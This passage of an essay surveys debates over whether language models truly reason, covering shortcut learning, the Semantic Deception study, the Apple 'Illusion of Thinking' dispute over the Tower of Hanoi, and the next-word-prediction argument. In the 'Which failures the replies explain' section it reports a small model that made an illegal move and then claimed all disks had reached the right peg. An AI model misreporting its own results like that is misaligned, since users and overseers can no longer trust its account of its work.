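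Companies have an interest in describing AI in flattering terms. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* notes that they market chatbots as "assistants" and compare a model's intelligence to that of someone with an advanced degree. Gebru went further in a November interview with the journalist Gil Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, arguing that predictions of a godlike AI serve the people who make them even when the predictions are frightening. She hears in them the message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if they don't, which helps anyone who wants that control. She linked the rhetoric to the companies' plans to go public and their hopes for defence contracts.

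A financial motive is a good reason to distrust a company's account of its own product, particularly when nobody outside can repeat the test, but it doesn't show that the account is false. Drug companies profit from exaggerating what their drugs do, so we run trials rather than assume the drugs don't work. When outsiders can test a model themselves, or check a proof it wrote, they don't need to trust the company about that result.

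Gebru says that companies were talking more about danger ahead of selling shares, and that they are now using that danger as an excuse not to sell them. If the same motive explains both, the companies' behaviour can hardly count as evidence of that motive.

### Passing tests by shortcuts

The sceptics' best evidence comes from a series of experiments on language software from the late 2010s. One concerned a test of reasoning about arguments. Each question consisted of a claim, a reason for it and two further statements, and the program had to pick the statement that made the argument work. For instance, one argument was that Google isn't a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. This argument works if other search engines don't redirect to Google, but fails if they all do.

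Random guessing scores 50% on this test. The previous best program had scored 71%, and BERT scored 77%. *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, published in The Gradient in 2019, recounts that Niven and Kao, who ran the experiment, were suspicious of their own result. They found that single words such as "not", "is" and "do" predicted the right statement more often than chance. When they hid parts of the argument, including the claim or the reason, it became impossible to reason about, yet BERT could still score 71%. When they rewrote the test so that the words no longer helped, BERT fell to the level of chance. They concluded that their original results were meaningless.

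Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen found the same kind of problem in natural language inference, where a program has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A program can do well on ordinary examples by predicting that the second sentence follows whenever it reuses the words of the first. This fails with a pair such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", so the researchers built a test from pairs on which such rules give the wrong answer. In a passage that The Gradient quotes, they conclude that standard neural networks "are prone to adopting shallow heuristics" that work for most training examples, instead of learning the intended rule.

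These deflationary judgements turned out to be right, and the researchers supported them by identifying a shortcut, removing it and testing again, as Pfungst had done with Clever Hans. Someone who says a new model must be using a shortcut, without suggesting which one, doesn't have the same evidence. The experiments also don't show how common shortcuts are, because researchers who look for one and find nothing often have no paper to publish.

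Some tests are easier to pass by shortcuts than others. On a two-choice test, a program that uses a slight pattern in the wording will beat chance. Producing working software takes much more, although the program may have memorised a solution from its training data, which testers need to rule out separately.

### A sum disguised as a question

Sceptics have kept looking for simple tasks that capable models fail. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, December 2025) tested four models on additions written in a code. Each prompt introduced a calculation in new symbols, defined each symbol, and then gave the sum. In one case "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8, "capital" for 2, "of" for 5 and "France" for the plus sign. With the other symbols filled in, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" meant 34825 + 6071. The right answer was 40896, and a model that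 answered "Paris" had responded to the words' ordinary meaning instead of doing the sum.

The researchers wrote five sums and disguised each in five ways, from random letters up to a question that invites a one-word answer. They ran every prompt ten times. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced the correct total. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's r1 are reasoning models.

| What the sum looked like | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
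|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings of letters | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Unconnected words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| A statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| A request for a longer answer | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

Only the two reasoning models ever answered the sentence instead of doing the sum. GPT-4o never did, but it got more of the sums wrong as the sentences became more distracting. This shows that irrelevant meaning can cause errors even when a model understands the instructions well enough to attempt the calculation. A user who saw GPT-4o cope with the random letters would have greatly overestimated how well it would do with the questions.

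De Leeuw and colleagues draw a much bigger conclusion, that language models have no genuine capacity to reason. Their own table makes this hard to accept. The o1 model made no errors at four of the five levels and got 94% right at the last, so language models don't all share the weakness to the same degree. The researchers also didn't test people, who suffer from this kind of interference too. People are slower to name the colour of ink when it spells the name of a different colour, but nobody infers from this that they can't see colours.

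The scores are also less reliable than they look. Each comes from 50 attempts at only five sentences, so one awkward sentence could lower a score by 20 points. The researchers acknowledge that the instruction to "answer in one word" might affect the results for reasons that have little to do with handling symbols.

All four models were about a year old when the paper appeared. The researchers considered testing newer ones, but their access was too restricted for a full experiment. They tried a few of the hardest sentences on OpenAI's o3 through the ChatGPT website and report one example, in which o3 recognised the sum but wrongly answered 9496. This shows that o3 could fail, but not how often. The experiment is therefore good evidence about four models from around the start of 2025, but very little about the best systems of December 2026.

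### From one success to general ability

Even when a model succeeds at a task without using a shortcut, its success may show little about what else it can do. Bender complains that researchers have treated good scores on large sets of test questions as proof of general "visual understanding" or "natural language understanding". The Gradient recommended that, until researchers had checked a new test for shortcuts, they should report only a model's score on it and not claim that the model could do the task the test stood for.

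The best-known advocate of this kind of caution is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. He holds that they perform well on cases like those in their training data but unpredictably on others, so people can't rely on them in unusual situations. He has long recommended combining them with systems that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. In his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that making networks bigger wouldn't solve the problem. Later that year, before OpenAI released GPT-4, he predicted that it would still invent facts, reason unreliably and fall short of general intelligence.

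Marcus was right about invented facts, which remain a problem four years later. His talk of a wall looks much worse, given what AI systems can now do in programming and mathematics. He can fairly reply that some of the progress came from connecting networks to tools that follow explicit rules, such as calculators and proof checkers, which is close to what he recommended. A system can be unreliable on all kinds of tasks and still do things that very few people can, and it may be very useful wherever checking an answer is easier than finding one.

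As with Brooks's argument about machines, the rule against generalising from one success applies equally to a single failure. If a model does well on hundreds of unfamiliar tasks in different fields, that is a reason to think it more likely to succeed at the next one than it was at the first, though it doesn't prove that the model can do everything.

### What a strict default assumes

Sceptics often treat their caution as the neutral starting point. The Gradient said that when a model does well, researchers should presume it has learned nothing useful until somebody shows that it has. Anyone who believes this is making a claim about what models are likely to have learned, even though it sounds like a rule of method.

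People can draw different conclusions from the same test results because they started with different assumptions. Suppose that a system with some ability is twice as likely to pass a certain kind of test as a system without it. Someone who starts out thinking the ability is as likely as not will put it at 67% after one pass. Someone who starts at 1% will need seven passes in a row to think it more likely than not, even if the tests are independent. Both have reasoned correctly from the results and disagree only because of their starting figures, which need evidence too.

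In 2019, a low estimate of what AI systems could do was easy to defend, because researchers kept finding that systems got impressive scores by relying on telltale words, and no language program could do much outside the narrow tasks its developers had trained it for. Anyone who gives the same estimate today has to explain why the record since then shouldn't raise it.

The strict rule is easier to defend as a rule about action than as a rule about belief. A hospital can refuse to let a model choose treatments until trials show that it does so safely, even if its doctors expect the trials to succeed. Overestimating the model could kill patients, so the burden of proof belongs with the people who say it is able. That burden shifts to the people who deny the ability when the concern is that a model could help someone break into the hospital's computers, because the dangerous mistake then is to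 underestimate it.

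## What failed and passed tests show

People who think AI is habitually underrated tend to excuse a model's failures, while those who favour caution tend to suspect a trick when it passes. A third view is that neither habit can replace experiments, and that researchers have to test a system's abilities one at a time. The philosopher Elliott Sober took this view in the earlier debate about animal minds. He said that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism", a remark that Millière and Rathkopf quote. On this view, researchers don't need a standing rule for or against higher abilities to protect them from bias.

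A passed or failed test usually has more than one possible explanation.

### Methods from the study of babies and animals

Melanie Mitchell's lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, is mostly about how to tell such explanations apart. She wants AI researchers to borrow methods from people who study babies and animals. Those researchers can't assume that their subjects approach a task as an adult human would, so they look for other ways a subject could have passed, vary the task to see whether the subject still passes, and check whether a failure had a cause unrelated to the ability being tested.

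One of her examples began in 2007, when psychologists showed babies as young as six months a puppet show about a wooden circle trying to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed the circle up, and in another a square pushed it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the triangle, and the psychologists concluded that babies prefer those who help. In 2012 another group noticed that the circle had bounced at the top of the hill but not at the bottom. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the babies chose each puppet about half the time. The original study's lead author replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows might have hidden what the circle was trying to do. In 2024, researchers at 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more babies and found no significant preference for the helper.

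It took 17 years to get this far with one ability. Mitchell says such exchanges are common in psychology but rare in AI, where people often dismiss repeated experiments as "incremental". AI researchers also have less time because the models they study go out of date quickly.

Mitchell's own group found that a single set of scores can both overrate and underrate models. They used ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles that are each about a simple idea, such as inside and outside. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The group asked o3, Claude and Gemini to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour, and got the answer right, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people who got the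 answer right. In the other cases the models gave a rule that was wrong or that relied on something irrelevant, such as the numerical size of the digits. Counting only correct grids would therefore have overrated the models' grasp of the ideas. It would have underrated their grasp when they received pictures instead, because although they did badly, they sometimes stated the right rule and then failed for an unrelated reason, such as misjudging the size of the grid.

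But an unintended rule that fits every example is not obviously a mistake. Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism to treat a solution as not competent because it works differently from the human one. In their example, a system that looks up memorised sums can't add, because it fails on any sum it hasn't stored, but one with a general method can add even if no human uses that method. The good reason to worry about a rule based on digits is that it may stop working when somebody assigns different digits to the colours, which a tester can check.

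### The robustness argument

Varying a task in this way often leads to a particular argument for denying that a model has an ability. A model passes a test, somebody changes the test slightly, the model fails, and a critic concludes that the ability was never there. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out this robustness argument in three steps:

1. If a model has an ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
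2. The model fails at a task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

They compare the model to a student who does well in her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance in other teachers' tests. The tutor would reasonably wonder whether she had cheated or memorised the answers.

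The argument shows only that confidence should fall, and how far depends on what else could explain the failure. The words "is enough" in the first step matter because very few tasks require only one ability. A written arithmetic test also requires reading, so if the student had lost her glasses before she sat the other tests, the tutor could learn very little from them about her arithmetic.

People also fail altered versions of easy tasks. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", without noticing that it should be Noah. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle about a boy whose father dies in a car crash. A surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son, and the expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models still gave this answer when users changed the riddle so that the mother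 had died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues quote a user who concluded that AI was "still at the point of pure regurgitation". The mistake is a good reason to check a model's answers to questions that resemble famous ones, but it doesn't prove that models can't reason, any more than the Moses mistake proves that people can't.

Critics also have to decide how much of a test to change. A model that memorised the original story may still pass if the tester changes only the names, but larger changes may make the test require abilities that the original didn't.

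### Obstacles that researchers have removed

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make an able language model fail, with experiments on each.

A test may demand a skill besides the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank tested whether models were sensitive to grammar by asking them which was the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences, without asking a question. A model that reliably assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence is sensitive to grammar, even if it can't answer questions about it. The models often did better by this measure.

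A model may also fail a test because it can't do enough computation before answering. Theorists have shown that language models of the usual design can't solve many problems that require a sequence of steps if they have to answer immediately. Writing out the steps helps, but it combines extra computation with the skill of explaining one's working. Geiping and colleagues separated the two by building an experimental model that could repeat an internal calculation as often as they chose before it produced any text. One task was to fill a gap in a sentence about somebody who had put glow sticks in jars to make lamps and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". With no retraining and no change to the question, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

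Finally, one learned mechanism can interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that was learning modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network memorised the sums in its training data and also developed a general method, but it kept failing on new sums until the memorised answers had faded. The researchers looked inside the network and saw that the general method was already there while the scores were still poor. This is unusually direct evidence of a hidden ability, but the network was tiny and the task simple. Researchers can't yet inspect most abilities of a large language model in the same way.

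### When people and models sit different tests

Obstacles like these can spoil a comparison between people and machines. Lakretz and colleagues tested both on sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", in which each verb has to agree with a noun some distance away, and people did better. Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with more layers than the people had faced. A few examples could hardly have taught a model English grammar, so they most likely made the task clear.

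An exchange about analogies had a less clear outcome. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 could match or beat the average person at several kinds of analogy, including letter puzzles. If abc changes to abd, pqrs should change to pqrt. Martha Lewis and Mitchell gave later GPT models the same kind of puzzle with made-up alphabets that reordered some letters or replaced letters with symbols such as % and &. People solved these about as well as the originals, but the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

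Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles require counting. To find what comes after a letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to work out the letter's position in a list, which language models did unreliably unless they could run a program or work through the steps carefully. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the list. This plausibly explains the failures on the letter puzzles, because counting is separate from seeing the analogy. However, Lewis and Mitchell also altered number puzzles and analogies between stories, and in most cases the models again coped worse than people did. Poor counting would hardly prevent a model from comparing two stories. The reply may therefore explain the failures with alphabets without showing that the models' ability was as general as people's.

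Chatbots have also famously miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Before a model processes a word, software divides it into tokens and replaces each token with a number. It might divide "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model receives three numbers and no letters. The model can count the r's only if it has learned how each token is spelled. Grzankowski and colleagues say this is more like a limitation of perception than of thought. Testers can check the explanation by typing the word with spaces between the letters, which normally gives each letter its own token. If a model still miscounted just as often, tokens would no longer be a good explanation.

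### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published a study of reasoning models. Critics of AI took it as proof that these models don't really reason, while defenders of AI said the tests were faulty.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) doubted the scores that companies quote from mathematics tests, because the models might have seen similar questions in training. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern and adds that a high score may simply reflect a larger allowance of computation. The Apple researchers therefore used four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps, with a program to check every move. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini.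 Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds failed once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Surprisingly, putting a method for solving the puzzle in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

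Most of the argument was about one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi. The player has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom, and must move the whole stack to the third peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player must move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the total is 2ⁿ − 1. The table shows how quickly the number of moves grows. It is based on ten tokens per move, and its last column gives the chance of a perfect run for a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

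| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

### Which failures the replies explain

Lawsen (2025) gives the figure of ten tokens per move in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that appeared within days and was mostly written by the AI model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that the answer for 13 disks wouldn't fit within 64,000 tokens, so no model could have passed, however well it reasoned. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

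Lawsen also found that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. The puzzles have no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, but the researchers had counted the models' answers to them as failures. They now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs.

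Both corrections were necessary, but neither explains the main result. The models began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks, where the answer takes up a small fraction of the limit. Shojaee and colleagues' revised study reports that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models cut their answers short, citing one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move near the beginning. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that made an illegal move at step 23 of 127 in the seven-disk puzzle, continued for another 40 steps, and reported that all the disks had reached the right peg.

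Other critics blamed the accumulation of small errors. As the table shows, a model that is right 99.9% of the time will usually fail the ten-disk puzzle even if it never misunderstands anything. This must be part of the explanation, because any model that sometimes slips will do worse on longer lists. But the Apple results don't fit a constant rate of slips. Something about the bigger puzzles made each move less reliable. If half of all attempts had gone wrong by move 40, the accuracy per move would be about 98.3%, and the same model would solve the five-disk puzzle only 58% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it nearly every time. In another case, it got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

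Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether bad luck caused the failures. Language models normally choose each token partly at random. When the researchers switched this randomness off, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse, solving none of the eight-disk puzzles instead of 18%, so unlucky choices were not the main cause. The main cause could still be mistakes in carrying out a sound plan, because a model without randomness will make the same mistake every time.

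Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the list of 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are common in training data, and that a model could reproduce one without understanding the puzzle. This is a fair objection to treating the program as proof of reasoning, but if a model can write out the method, from memory or otherwise, then not knowing the method isn't why it failed to list the moves. This would also explain why putting the method in the prompt didn't help.

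### Later experiments

The length of the answers does not fully explain these failures. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and then had it continue from where it had stopped. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did even worse and often got stuck in loops.

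The same researchers found the opposite with River Crossing. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, an 11-move puzzle that other models from the same year had failed in the Apple study. Shojaee and colleagues had cited those failures as a sign that reasoning models in general might be poor at keeping to constraints. Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled only with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

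In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models' ability to carry out a plan separately from their ability to make one. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The models had all the information they needed and only had to work out the next sum. Most got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

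Part of the reason is that the models copied their own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, the models made more errors later on. Reasoning models didn't have this problem and completed many more steps. In a single answer, GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 and Claude Sonnet 4 could carry out 432. Sinha and colleagues also give a formula for how small improvements in accuracy lengthen the tasks a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects an error, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that would hardly show on an ordinary test can therefore turn almost certain failure on a long task into likely success.

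In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported a perfect solution to the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, and asked it for one move at a time. Each request contained the positions of the disks, the previous move and a method for choosing the next one. Their program discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept asking for the same move until one answer had come up three more times than any other.

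Voting greatly reduces the error rate if the errors are independent. Suppose the model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. The right answer then gets three votes ahead first with probability *p*³/(*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³). At 99.9% accuracy, a perfect run would be practically impossible without voting. Voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion times, so the chance of any error in the whole solution falls to about one in a thousand.

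Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. Bigger puzzles had been harder for the models in the Apple study, but here the model had the method in front of it and had to think about only one move at a time. The finding supports the view that the earlier models failed to keep a long procedure on track, rather than that each move was beyond them. GPT-4.1 mini could not solve the 20-disk puzzle alone. The system that could solve it also relied on the researchers' method and on their program, which kept the record and counted the votes.

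Voting doesn't fix every failure, either. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried a similar approach on Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of pieces have to change places. OpenAI's o4-mini handled most moves reliably, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time and tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so more votes only confirmed the error. With voting, it solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces on each side but only 16% with 12, even though the 12-piece puzzle takes just 168 moves. When Pushkin and Abbé had the model look eight moves ahead wherever its answers disagreed, it solved 56% of the 12-piece puzzles and 76% of those with 13. Different models got stuck at largely different moves, so the hard moves probably reflect weaknesses of particular models rather than a limit on language models in general.

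### How to keep a claim of competence testable

The Hanoi experiments also show how easily a defender of AI can keep naming new obstacles. The defender can blame a model's failure on the length of the answer. If the model still fails with shorter answers, the defender can say it needed to be given the method, and if it fails with the method, that it needed votes. Safety testers face a similar problem in elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, because they have to decide when to stop trying. They can also help too much, since a system will pass any test if the helper does the task for it.

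Millière and Rathkopf's partial safeguard is to accept an obstacle as an excuse only if it lowers performance and has nothing to do with the ability in question. An experiment can establish the first condition, but the second depends on what was claimed. Lawsen complained that the Apple tests couldn't "distinguish reasoning from typing", while Shojaee and colleagues regard following a long series of logical steps as part of reasoning. Both sides could avoid much of this disagreement by making narrower claims. For example, they could make separate claims about whether a model can state a method for the Tower of Hanoi and whether it can list 1,023 correct moves without help, since it may have only one of these abilities.

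A defender who blames an obstacle should also say in advance how to remove it, how much they expect the score to rise, and what result would count as a real failure. For the altered alphabets, testers could number the letters so that the model no longer has to count them. They would first check that this worked by asking the model which letter comes two places after another. They would also give the numbered alphabet to a simple program that can look up positions but can't find analogies, to check that the numbers didn't give away the answers. If the model passed the counting check and then solved the analogies as well as people do, the original failure would have been little evidence about its grasp of analogy. If it passed the counting check but still failed the analogies, its defenders could no longer blame the counting.

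## Whether "it only predicts the next word" settles the matter

Some people think experiments like these are unnecessary. They say we already know that a language model is a program that predicts the next word, and that such a program can't reason, however well it seems to. If they are right, we can learn no more about a model's abilities from a perfect score than from a poor one.

### The origin argument

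This is an origin argument, which denies an ability because of how developers made the system. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers made the model by training it to predict the next word.
2. A system made in this way cannot have the ability in question.
3. The model therefore lacks the ability, whatever it does in tests.

The first premise is true of at least the first stage of training. The argument depends mainly on the second, which people seldom state because the word "only" in "it only predicts the next word" already implies it.

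Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish two ways of defending the second premise. One is to say that the ability requires a particular history. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does this when it argues that models don't understand, because their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The other is to say that next-word prediction already explains everything the model does, so we have no reason to suppose that it also has the ability.

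We can often explain a model's answer both by next-word prediction and by an ability, because the model can use the ability to make the prediction. For example, it can continue "2 + 2 =" by adding. "It predicts the next word" is also true of every answer a model gives, right or wrong, so we can't use it to work out which sums the model will get right. If a model matches superficial patterns, we should expect it to fail when a tester alters the question. Some critics draw the same conclusion from the fact that it predicts the next word, but a model with a general method would predict the next word too.

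Knowing how developers trained a model can still help us guess where it will go wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released in October 2024. When they gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". It had no information about any such person, but in ordinary text the name of a sport usually comes next. When asked the same thing in a chat, for which Anthropic had trained it further, it said it couldn't find a record of him. The model's training was a good reason to test for this kind of guessing, but only the test could show how often it happened.

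### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) make the most careful case, in *Climbing towards NLU*, that next-word training limits what a system can learn. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. They write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention that someone can use *e* to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. They argue that a system that has only seen expressions has no way to learn which intentions go with them.

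In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A talked about ropes and nails. Later, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus can't help, and the bear eats A.

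Bender and Koller give two more cases besides the octopus. In the first, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but with no information about what the programs do when they run, has to give the output of a program. In the second, a model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that these tests are unfair and say that this is the point, because the training left out what the tests require.

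### What the octopus could still do

Bender and Koller make a claim about meaning and a claim about behaviour, and the second doesn't follow from the first. Bowman made this point about translation, and Bender and Koller nearly make it themselves when they discuss translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages. They write that if these programs became as accurate as those that learn from paired translations, accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding.

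Their claim about behaviour is that the octopus will eventually give itself away, because people constantly say new things and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that the octopus can't use regularities in the text to work out a reply it hasn't stored. A needs only a useful sentence about sticks and bears, and a large library contains a good deal of information about both, whereas the octopus has read only the chat of two people. Bender and Koller say that more text would make no difference. They are right about whether the octopus has the link to the outside world, but their claim is doubtful when it comes to whether A gets good advice.

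Bender and Koller tried their bear-attack emergency on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and one of its suggestions began "Take one stick and punch the bear". They also asked it five times to continue "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that such sums were beyond "any pure LM", meaning a model trained only to predict text. In the same year, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, a model of this kind, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. So Bender and Koller were wrong about what next-word training could produce, even if they were right that GPT-3 didn't know what the numbers meant.

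### Training to predict can teach other things

The usual reply to the origin argument is that a training goal doesn't determine how a model achieves it. For example, natural selection favours whatever helps animals reproduce, and it produced eyes.

A language model produces one word at a time, but its training also rewards it for preparing for later words. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain how in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. When a model predicts the twentieth word of a passage, it draws on calculations it made at earlier words, and if the prediction is poor, training adjusts those calculations too. A calculation at the fifth word can therefore develop because it helps with the twentieth, even if it is useless for the sixth. When the researchers blocked the training signal from later words in one toy task, the models could not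 learn the task.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the rhyme with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal activity associated with "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers altered that activity, the line tended to end differently. They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed it in the rest.

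Experiments with the board game Othello show both what a model can learn from form alone and how its training goal limits what it learns. Researchers trained models on lists of moves, without showing them a board, and could then read much of the position of the pieces from the models' internal activity. Others found that this internal representation of the board was unreliable, especially for positions that allowed the same next moves. Rofin and colleagues found that the model represented squares less accurately when they didn't affect which moves were legal next, and so weren't needed for its next prediction.

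*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising next-word error is enough to make a model's longer passages indistinguishable from its training text. If a test could tell the two apart, one could use it to improve the model's next-word predictions, so the error would not yet be as low as possible. The theorem describes a model that has minimised this error, which a real model may not have done. A model that perfectly imitated its training text would also imitate the mistakes in it.

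This undermines the second premise, because it shows that next-word training can produce more than guessing. It doesn't establish that a particular model has a particular ability, since a model can be trained on many examples of valid reasoning and still not learn to reason.

### Developers now train for more than prediction

The first premise is also out of date. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than just adding a filter on top. Tools can also improve a model's performance. On a genetics test, a language model connected to online databases scored 0.83 out of 1, while models without tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

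This matters for Bender and Koller's argument, because they limited it to systems trained only to predict strings of text. Their Java model had no information about what programs do when they run, whereas a model rewarded whenever its code passes a test has some. Many developers also train models on text paired with images, which Bender and Koller excluded from their example of the jumping dogs. Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn meaning to the extent that its training data connects text to something outside it. Their argument therefore no longer covers most of the systems people use, though it doesn't follow that those systems understand everything they write.

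A critic can revise the first premise to say that developers trained the model to predict words and then to earn rewards, but the critic would still have to show that a system trained this way can't have the ability. GPT-3 could add without any of this later training, so one can defend some abilities without pointing to that training.

### Brains and neurons

If we could conclude that a model can't reason because it only multiplies matrices, we could conclude the same about a person because their brain only fires neurons. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that most people accept both a psychological and a biological explanation of the same human act. Anyone who treats psychological and mechanical explanations of a machine as rivals has to explain why machines differ from people in this respect.

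The comparison shows that a description of a system's smallest parts doesn't rule out an ability. It gives no reason to think the ability is present either, since a rock is also "only atoms" and can't reason. Critics can name a relevant difference, such as the lack of a body, but then they need evidence that the ability requires one. Arithmetic doesn't require a body, because pocket calculators can do it.

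Bender and Koller do offer evidence of this kind about language. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and English-learning babies picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person who interacted with them but not from recordings. This is good evidence that children need contact with other people to learn a language, but much weaker evidence about a system that learns by a different process, from text containing far more words than any child will hear.

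### A lookup table, a calculator and a pupil

Someone may accept that a model has learned a general method but object that people use a different one. Millière and Rathkopf criticise this objection as mechanistic chauvinism.

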